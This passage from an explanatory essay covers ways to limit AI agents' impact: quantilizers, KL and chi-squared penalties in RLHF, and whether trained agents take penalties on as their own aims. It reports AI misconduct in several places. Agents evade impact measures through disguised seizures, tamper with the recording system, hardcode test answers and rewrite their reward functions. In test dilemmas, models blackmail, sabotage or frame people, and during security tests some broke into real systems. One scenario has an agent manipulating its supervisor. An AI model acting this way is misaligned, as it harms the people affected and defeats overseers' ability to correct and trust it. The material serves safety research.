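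On the estate, the top of the scale is 13. If bare land sets the bottom at 0, the unrestrained agent destroys 31% of what people had, and the agent whose penalty overlooks the marsh destroys about 2%. Here, even an imperfect penalty prevents most of the damage from an incomplete objective, but only because people can do without the marsh. If the marsh were the only thing keeping a town from flooding, overlooking it would be a disaster, and the penalty on cutting down trees would do nothing to prevent it.

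## Staying close to trusted behaviour

An impact penalty compares the world with how it would have been without the agent. Designers could instead compare the agent's behaviour with that of a person or model they trust. This requires no impact measure, only a trusted *policy* (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that rarely does anything terrible. Developers have widely used a version of this method to train language models, so they have far more practical experience with it than with impact penalties.

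### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper. It ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by how well they do the task, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. For the strawberry task, the trusted policy might be to propose plans as a group of biologists would. With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1% of those plans, each with probability proportional to how likely the biologists would be to propose it. With q = 1 it imitates the biologists, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over every plan they might conceivably propose.

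Write p(a) for the trusted policy's probability of taking action a, and P(a) for the quantilizer's. The best fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. All other actions get probability zero, apart from a possible tie at the boundary. So for every action,

P(a) ≤ p(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

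expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted policy. Suppose one in a million of the biologists' plans would cause a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The chance reaches that limit only if every catastrophic plan is among the top 1%.

The designers never have to specify c. The disguised seizure got past the impact measure because its measured impact was low, but a quantilizer chooses it at most 100 times as often as the biologists would, however well disguised it is. The same limit applies to building a subagent. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing does better at the task while keeping this guarantee for every possible kind of harm.

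The strength of the guarantee depends on the trusted policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, warned that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If the biologists' usual plans carry large risks offset by large benefits, the quantilizer may multiply the risks without keeping the benefits.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes each of n decisions separately, a particular sequence of decisions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the trusted policy. With q = 0.01, three decisions can make a sequence a million times as likely, so for a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy, the bound on its probability rises to 1.

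Taylor illustrated this with a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. The trusted policy decides each trade by tossing a coin, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. But another computer might record the trades as ones and zeros and eventually run the record as software. A million trades could then produce the code of a dangerous AI, which coin tosses would almost never do.

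If each decision causes harm separately, the quantilizer's total expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy, but it still grows with the number of decisions. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision, it causes 0.001 catastrophes on average over 1,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause 0.1.

Designers can restore the original bound by having the agent quantilize whole plans instead of single steps. The agent then selects only once, from the top 1% of complete plans, so it improves much less on the people it imitates.

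In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The ordinary agents exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

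Carey also showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can *underrate* an action. Without that limit, the quantilizer might avoid a very valuable action, and only pure imitation has a guarantee.

### The KL penalty

Language-model developers usually subtract a penalty instead of sampling from the best fraction. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the language model to get a high predicted score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on this score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so RLHF typically includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, often an earlier version of the same model:

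score = reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) ÷ p(a) )

Here p is the reference model's probability, and β has the same role as λ. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the agent ever does something the reference model gives zero probability.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this formula multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a one-in-a-million catastrophe gets a reward 1 higher than everything else. At β = 0.2, it becomes about 150 times as likely, similar to the increase under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. At β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the agent causes it about 2% of the time.

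If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, which gives designers the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. They lose this guarantee if the reward has no upper limit. The penalty is also an average over everything the agent does, so rare departures from the reference add little to it. An agent that causes the one-in-a-million catastrophe 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not do this, even though its own KL can be as high as 4.6 nats.

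### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how badly this can go. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good when people aim for it.) They treated the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with stock-market returns.

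If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies get an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. One such policy matches the reference policy except that it very occasionally produces an enormous error. In the table below, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed one. The policy in each case adds at least 10 to the average reward.

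| What the agent does | KL with heavy tails | KL with light tails |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000, 1% of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Error above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the larger error incurs a smaller KL penalty. People gain nothing from that error, because the agent acts exactly like the reference model the rest of the time. When the errors are light-tailed, the KL stays near 10 nats and the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true value has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β falls.

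The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and neither reward model was large.

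Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results, because errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true value. In one of the paper's examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but occurs only in mediocre answers, so selecting hard for reward produces mediocre answers. Capping the reward would rule out the extreme policies in the table, but a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

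### Imitations of trusted people

So far the reference has been the trusted policy itself, but designers usually have only a model trained to imitate it, such as a language model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that keeping an agent close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

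Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the imitation gives it a 1% chance because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. An agent that does it 1% of the time can have a KL of zero from the imitation and an infinite KL from the people. Training doesn't reliably remove the problem, because it pushes the imitation to give a fair probability to whatever people do, and the imitation can do that while still giving 1% to something they avoid.

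The gap is largest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues studied an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and favours the simple ones. One possible pattern is "act like a person until some particular event happens, then maximise reward." Before the event, this pattern predicts exactly what a person would do, so no amount of past data counts against it. The imitator must therefore give it weight in proportion to how simple the event and the reward are to describe. An agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue near-maximal reward at a modest total KL. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

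No real imitator works quite like this, so they also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent's behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's own by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing as well. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

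Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once both sides had been silent a few times, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost none. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget contained at least as large a share of empty messages, even though the divergence per word was lower. Another language model rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour found in one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers are silent even that often. A silent teacher is not catastrophic, but a fairly tight limit still allowed behaviour that the people being imitated would almost never show.

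One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator assigns it zero. As long as the set includes the correct model, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real person. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

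### Which distance to penalise

One advantage of KL as a measure of distance is that any limit on it would forbid the agent from doing something the trusted policy never does. A 1% limit on total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would let the agent do such a thing 1% of the time.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argued that designers can do better than KL in two ways. The first is to compare the situations that the agent and the trusted policy end up in, as well as their choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the stated objective gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy each time. This hardly changed its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range.

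Their other change is to replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ P(a)² ÷ p(a) − 1

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL when the agent does something rare. If the agent causes the one-in-a-million catastrophe 1% of the time, KL is 0.08 but χ² is about 100. In the heavy-tailed table, χ² rises from about 100,000 in the first row to 100 million in the second, so the larger error no longer gets a smaller penalty.

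Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for stated objectives that correlate with the true one under the trusted policy. If the correlation is r, then

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × ( stated gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

where both gains are measured against the trusted policy, in standard deviations, and χ² compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. With r = 0.8, a stated gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5.

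The penalties were tested in simulations where the stated objective was known to be flawed. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
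| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster seen in the "no penalty" column. On the glucose task, the ordinary KL penalty did this by keeping the agent about as good as the trusted policy, while the χ² penalty allowed a real improvement. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, comparing situations adds nothing, and χ² did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, where the reference model scored 16.37). The difference should matter more for agents that take many steps.

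These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the experimenters could find only because they knew the true reward. Designers wouldn't know it, so they couldn't choose the weight this way. Comparing situations also brings back some of the difficulty of measuring impact, since someone has to decide how to describe a situation. Laidlaw and colleagues made the comparison with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies apart, and a capable agent might learn to fool it.

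### What developers do now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base model. That was no longer a safe assumption in 2025, when many developers began using problems with checkable answers to train models to reason. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such projects, lists several that dropped the penalty, including DAPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL.

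The main complaint is that the penalty holds the model too close to the reference. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that keeping the penalty on in the second stage of training pulled the model back towards the reference until the two were almost identical. The survey reports that the model's score on a mathematics competition then levelled off, and Skywork's developers removed the penalty. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers kept a KL term but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak one or none could work better for mathematics.

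*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar answers, whereas a program can check a mathematical result directly. This makes sense for mathematics but is less convincing for programming, where agents often exploit gaps in the tests.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) still describes the KL term as typical and warns that models trained with no constraint often produce nonsense. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model on example tasks with a penalty for departing from a frozen copy, mainly to preserve the model's existing abilities. *FG-ExPO* (2026) loosens the penalty on problems the model finds hard and tightens it on easy ones. This helps the model explore, but a model stuck on a hard problem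 may also have the most to gain from cheating.

An agent can be trained with a KL penalty and still not be held close to a trusted model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the agent with a recent snapshot of itself, which keeps training stable but lets the agent drift any distance over time. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that a common way of programming the penalty usually miscalculates how the model should be adjusted, so training doesn't enforce the intended limit. Published training recipes mostly treat the penalty as a setting to adjust for performance, and many developers drop it when it hinders performance. These recipes come from open models and research papers, and the largest closed developers may do something different.

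### The price of staying close

Skywork's result is a small example of a general drawback. The quantilizer can make any action, good or bad, at most 1/q times as likely as usual. Suppose the biologists would find a workable plan for copying the strawberry once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would find one at most once in ten million attempts. To give it an even chance of success, the designers would have to lower q to two in a billion or less. The bound on the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe would then be at least 500, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

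A KL limit has the same problem. Choosing the billion-to-one plan half the time requires a KL divergence of about 9.7 nats, and a limit that high would also let an agent cause the one-in-a-million catastrophe almost three quarters of the time. Whenever the brilliant plan is rarer than the disastrous one, any limit loose enough to allow the brilliant plan also allows the disastrous one.

Designers could choose a better reference than unaided biologists, such as biologists working with an AI they have already tested. They would then need to be confident that this combination almost never does anything catastrophic, which is harder to establish for methods nobody has used before. Cohen and colleagues thought their pessimistic imitator could support "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe, but they had no way to reach the best possible performance.

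An impact penalty would let the agent use a method no person would think of, as long as its measured effects were small. Designers might therefore still want an impact measure despite its gaps. An agent held close to human behaviour is safer largely because it gives up the unfamiliar plans that would make a superhuman agent worth building.

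## Whether trained agents adopt the penalty as their own aim

An impact penalty restrains an agent only if it affects what the agent chooses. Designers can build the penalty into how the agent chooses, or train the agent with it and hope that its effect lasts.

### Two places to put the penalty

A planner can calculate the penalty for every plan it considers and subtract it from the plan's score before choosing. The strawberry agent works this way. The formula is part of how the agent decides, so the penalty applies even to plans that nobody has tried, whether or not the agent cares about impact in any other sense.

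Alternatively, the penalty can be part of the reward only during training. A training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, and the designers then deploy the network without the penalty. The KL penalty works this way, so a finished chatbot doesn't calculate its distance from the reference model before it answers.

In most arguments about impact measures, people assumed the agent was a planner, but developers mostly make today's language-model agents by training them. A few systems, such as Overman and Bayati's, do apply a penalty while the agent works.

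Trained agents and planners differ little in a gridworld. The agent can try every move in every square many times, so standard learning methods provably arrive at the behaviour a planner would choose, the one with the highest penalised score. A real agent can't try everything, and would soon destroy itself if it tried. What it learns depends on which actions it happened to try and on how its network generalises from them.

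A common family of training algorithms, the *policy-gradient* methods, adjusts the network after each attempt roughly as follows:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the attempt's actions more likely)

Suppose the box-moving robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.5 for breaking the vase. In four attempts, it breaks the vase twice and walks around it twice, so its rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The algorithm makes the detours more likely because their rewards are above average, and the collisions less likely because theirs are below. If the robot had broken the vase all four times, every reward would have equalled the average, and the penalty would not have changed its behavior. The algorithm only adjusts the network and never gives it the reward formula.

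### Turner's correction

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that agents trained with policy-gradient methods do not, in general, aim at reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so training strengthens rules like "if there's trash ahead, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but it has no particular reason to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to pursue button presses, and it would then put away less trash.

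Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal, and liking red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up caring about many other things.

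The same reasoning applies to a penalty. A robot that has learned to walk around the vase might care about not damaging things, or it might have a habit of steering around fragile-looking objects at floor level or of keeping to the left side of that room. All three dispositions get the same reward in training.

Turner has applied this correction to his own work, adding a notice to the 2018 post that proposed AUP and to a later one about the gridworld experiments. He warns that the posts treat reward functions as specifying goals, which he now calls a misconception. He compares reward to a setting for how much the network should learn from each piece of data. His theorems about AUP are still true, because they concern which plan gets the highest score, but they don't show what an agent trained on that score would pursue.

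### Replies to Turner

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Critics cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves for the ones most likely to win. Turner had limited his main claim to methods without this kind of search, and thought that whether reward is the target probably depended on how much of an agent's computation is search done while it acts.

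Another critic thought this limit was too large a concession. People plan ahead using a model of the world, at least for important decisions, and any AI capable enough to be dangerous would presumably do so too. This is a good reason not to assume that highly capable agents will resemble bundles of habits. But a planner needs a goal, and reward is only one possibility. The trash robot, for example, could use an excellent model of the world to plan how to put away more trash.

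Other critics thought Turner had put the question badly. One wanted to separate what the training algorithm optimises, which is reward, from what the resulting agent optimises, which could be something else, and expected most researchers to answer sensibly once someone made that distinction. Another said the answer depends on the details, as does whether a learning algorithm will find the true hypothesis. Both critics concede the main point for impact penalties, that training with even a perfect formula doesn't guarantee what the agent will care about.

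By 2025, Turner considered reward-seeking agents more likely than he had in 2022. He had assumed that a robot would come to like putting trash away before it had any concept of reward. But language models read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts like "this will score well" may already be there for training to strengthen. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, in stages, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

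That result is evidence against the most extreme kind of reward-seeking, but not against agents exploiting gaps in a test suite, which is common. Turner treats this as a separate phenomenon. An agent that hardcodes the answers to a test may be after reward, or it may have learned that passing tests is the job. Its written reasoning often doesn't show which, because "to get a higher reward, I should do this" can just mean that it is trying to do well.

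### What happens to the loopholes

The argument that a capable agent will get around the penalty looks different for each thing the agent might have learned.

If a trained agent has come to care about side effects, it can see that the disguised seizure takes control of the world's resources, and reject it. A planner chooses that seizure because the plan's measured impact is 2, but the trained agent isn't trying to lower a measured number. A flaw in the formula then matters only if it distorted what the agent learned, so this would be a better result than a planner with the same formula. However, the designers would be relying on the agent's own concept of a side effect, which nobody wrote down and which may be hard to inspect.

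An agent with a narrow habit also doesn't look for loopholes, but it has no restraint outside the situations where it acquired the habit. This could make it less safe than the planner. With a reasonable λ, the planner at least rejects the open seizure, whose measured impact is 1,000. A robot that has only learned to avoid vases would have no aversion to either the open seizure or the disguised one.

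The loophole argument is stronger for an agent that pursues reward. Such an agent aims for a low *recorded* penalty, which it can get by hiding its impact from the recording system or by taking control of that system. If it detects that nobody is scoring it after deployment, the penalty gives it no reason to limit its impact unless it expects more training.

Training can also reinforce the use of a loophole that the agent wasn't looking for. If the robot happens to do some damage that the measure misses, and finishes sooner as a result, the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. Training only reinforces what the agent actually does, so a robot could easily learn to do such damage by chance, but it won't arrive at a secret plan to take over the world that way.

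A planner can calculate the penalty for a takeover without anyone carrying one out, but training can't penalise a takeover that the agent never attempts. The agent would have to extend to takeovers the restraint it learned from being penalised for smaller side effects, such as breaking vases. The case for a training-time penalty therefore depends heavily on how well that restraint generalises.

### Penalising rule-breaking in training

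Li and Shi (2026) came about as close as anyone has to training a language-model agent with a side-effect penalty. In *RLVP*, they trained open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on system-administration and customer-service tasks. A fixed program checked each action against rules such as "read a file before changing it" and "don't repeat a request that someone has just refused". Breaking these rules didn't affect whether the agent finished the task, so a reward for finishing couldn't teach the agent to follow them.

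The agent earned a reward for the outcome, lost λ for each violation, and gained a separate credit for specific acts of compliance. Li and Shi also showed it a few scripted examples of good behaviour and phased out the penalties and credits once it complied reliably.

They then tested the agents on new instances of the same kinds of task. Agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method broke no rules in close to 100% of episodes, while their success rate stayed high and they took about as many actions as before. So a penalty during training can produce restraint that carries over to new cases. But the rules were the same as in training, so the agents could have passed with a collection of narrow habits.

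Li and Shi also used a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, in which an agent issues real commands inside an isolated computer system. Here the penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database.

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

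The penalised agent did less damage without becoming passive. The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between training runs. But results from a model that fails about nine tasks in ten are weak evidence about how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance, or whether a capable agent would find ways around it.

The method was easy to get wrong. In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, penalizing failed steps without rewarding progress or completed proofs drove success to almost zero in all three runs. An agent that attempts nothing makes no errors, so this is the training equivalent of setting λ too high. In a simulated airline customer service setting, general rules such as "confirm before calling" had a similar effect, because the agent could avoid every violation by never making the risky calls.

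In another experiment, an agent had to read an access-control file and request access before changing a protected file. It never did this in any attempt, so the credit for doing it could not reinforce the behavior, and success stayed at zero. A single demonstration fixed the problem. Designers could similarly show an agent examples of turning down a large, harmful opportunity, but they would have to think of the examples first.

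Another obstacle to extending the method from particular rules to impact in general is that no simple program can check whether an action has a large impact. Li and Shi used rules that a simple program could check, but they chose them by hand, which is the approach impact penalties were supposed to replace. When they let a copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model judge violations instead, the agent solved no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its reports were false alarms, which Li and Shi blame for the failure. A stronger judge might do better.

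### A penalty in the instructions

*The Helpful Agent Problem* put its penalty in the agents' instructions and left the weights of the model, GPT-6 Luna, unchanged. The researchers told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, and showed them a running record of the points lost. The experiment is therefore closer to applying a penalty when an agent chooses an action than to training with one, except that nothing forced the agents to take the penalty into account.

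Each condition covered 200 tasks in which the obvious favour would damage an absent team's software but a careful version would not. In two further conditions, the agents faced no penalty but received a report after each task showing which of the absent teams' tests had failed and which files were responsible. One version of the report also identified the exact edit.

| What the agents received | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
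|---|---|---|---|
| Their own results only | 77.5% | 43.9% | About 34% |
| Penalty and running record | 70.5% | 24.1% | About 17% |
| Report on files | 82.5% | 25.5% | About 21% |
| Report on files and exact edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | About 18% |

The more detailed report worked about as well as the penalty, and the agents who received it did more favours. The penalty may therefore have worked largely by letting the agents know they were hurting someone. The comparison is imperfect because the reports came with an instruction to take the failures into account.

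In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a page-size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service that used it, while agents with the penalty created a separate limit of 1,000 for the one service that needed it. In another task, the penalty stopped a harmless favour. Agents told to edit only what their own task required did no favours, even safe ones.

These results suggest that a current model can already avoid many side effects when prompted to. They don't show that the model has adopted avoiding them as its own aim. The agents' restraint came from text they were given, and the researchers didn't remove that text afterwards to see whether the restraint lasted.

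### Right answers and reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether trained restraint spreads. The researchers trained Claude mostly on examples of good behaviour, not with penalties, though they report similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

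| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem nearly solved. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

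In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only explained what the user should consider. This is unlike an agent deciding for itself whether to commit blackmail, but 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best on the audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

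A penalty gives the network much less to learn from. It marks an action as worse than the alternatives without giving a reason, so the network has to work out what the marked actions have in common. Nobody has directly compared training on explanations with training on a penalty, but if the result for ethical dilemmas also holds for side effects, designers who want a careful agent should put at least as much effort into explaining why side effects matter as into the penalty's formula.

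Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could send emails and run commands. The researchers think that where safety training left a gap, the model drew on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. In one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings are a small-scale warning about capability, because the restraint a model learned when it could only talk didn't fully extend to situations where it could act. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the tools were of no use in them.

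Later evidence from the same company is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey could see many unpublished attempts.

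Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic also blamed its operational security. But one of the two alignment problems it identified was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which an impact penalty is supposed to correct.

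Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so poor generalisation is not inevitable. However, all ten problems were well defined and had existing benchmarks, and there is no comparable benchmark for large impact.

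### The untested case

No study has tested whether a general aversion to large impact survives a large gain in capability. To test this, researchers would have to instil the aversion in a model using many kinds of side effect, train the model on other tasks until it was far more capable, and then offer it large-scale options it couldn't have used before.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this question. Li and Shi tested particular rules on small models. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning that was itself aimed at making the model harmless, but they say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods scale. The methods that worked on models 4.7 times larger show that a recipe can carry over to a bigger model, but not that one model keeps its restraint as it improves. Anthropic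 acknowledges that the study didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

That kind of training would put the aversion most at risk because it rewards the agent for finishing tasks. Li and Shi's agents broke rules in nearly every episode when trained on outcomes alone. Designers could keep the penalty throughout training, but it would then need to cover any new side effects the agent became able to cause.

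A more capable model should better understand what people mean by a side effect. If it already cares about avoiding side effects, it would also have a reason to preserve that aim, as Turner's robot has a reason not to turn itself into something that cares about buttons. But a takeover has little in common with a broken vase or a deleted directory, and the agent may never have learned to class them all as side effects. A version of the saturation problem could also arise if an agent that dislikes changing things eventually realises that everything it does changes the weather. Nobody knows whether it would then refine its idea of impact, stop acting, or abandon the idea.

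Researchers may also find it harder to tell what such an agent has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning is a less complete guide to its motives. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitoring methods that examine a model's internal activity. To show whether an agent has adopted an impact penalty as its own aim, these methods would have to distinguish an agent that aims to avoid large effects from one that hasn't yet had a use for them.

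## What low-impact agents could accomplish, alone and in numbers

Even if designers could keep an agent's impact low, the agent might not help with the problems people most want very capable AI to solve. A world with a great many such agents might also be unsafe.

### Large changes that people want

Curing a disease, deflecting an asteroid and stopping someone from releasing a dangerous AI are all large changes to the world, so a good impact measure should give each of them a high number.

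*Low impact* considers an AI that helps prevent another AI from turning many galaxies into paperclips. The first AI's actions partly determine the fate of those galaxies, so its impact is vast. If the penalty counted this effect, the AI would have a reason to help in whatever way was least likely to work. It could also offset its help by building machines that release dangerous AIs at random, which would keep the chance of disaster unchanged.

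Smaller tasks can run into the same conflict. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out that the mere news that an AI had done something might influence later AI development, economic policy and philosophy. If the AI can predict this, there may be no safe range for λ, in which case the AI either does nothing or has a large impact.

A low-impact agent can also come into conflict with the people giving it orders. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (Filan, 2019) describes an agent that receives one task a day. One evening it works out that tomorrow's task will probably be to bring on a new ice age. It can avoid that impact by manipulating its supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Some people think the manipulation would be right if the supervisor were an ordinary customer whom nobody should trust with the climate, but it would clearly be wrong if everyone affected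 had agreed on a project to make the Earth more habitable. Filan believed that every published method had this flaw by default. A reader objected that penalties comparing each action with inaction at that moment might avoid it. Filan answered the objection but later withdrew his answer.

### A limited agent for one decisive act

Yudkowsky wants limited agents because he thinks someone will have to do something ambitious. He expects that once too many groups can build AGI, one of them will destroy the world within months or a couple of years unless someone takes an action that prevents it, which he calls a *pivotal act*. He knew of none that people could carry out without very capable AI, so he looked for the least dangerous task that would be powerful enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he asked only for an AI that could carry out such an engineering task at a tolerable risk, not for one with exactly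 human values. Christiano doubted that a pivotal act was the only way to prevent dangerous AI.

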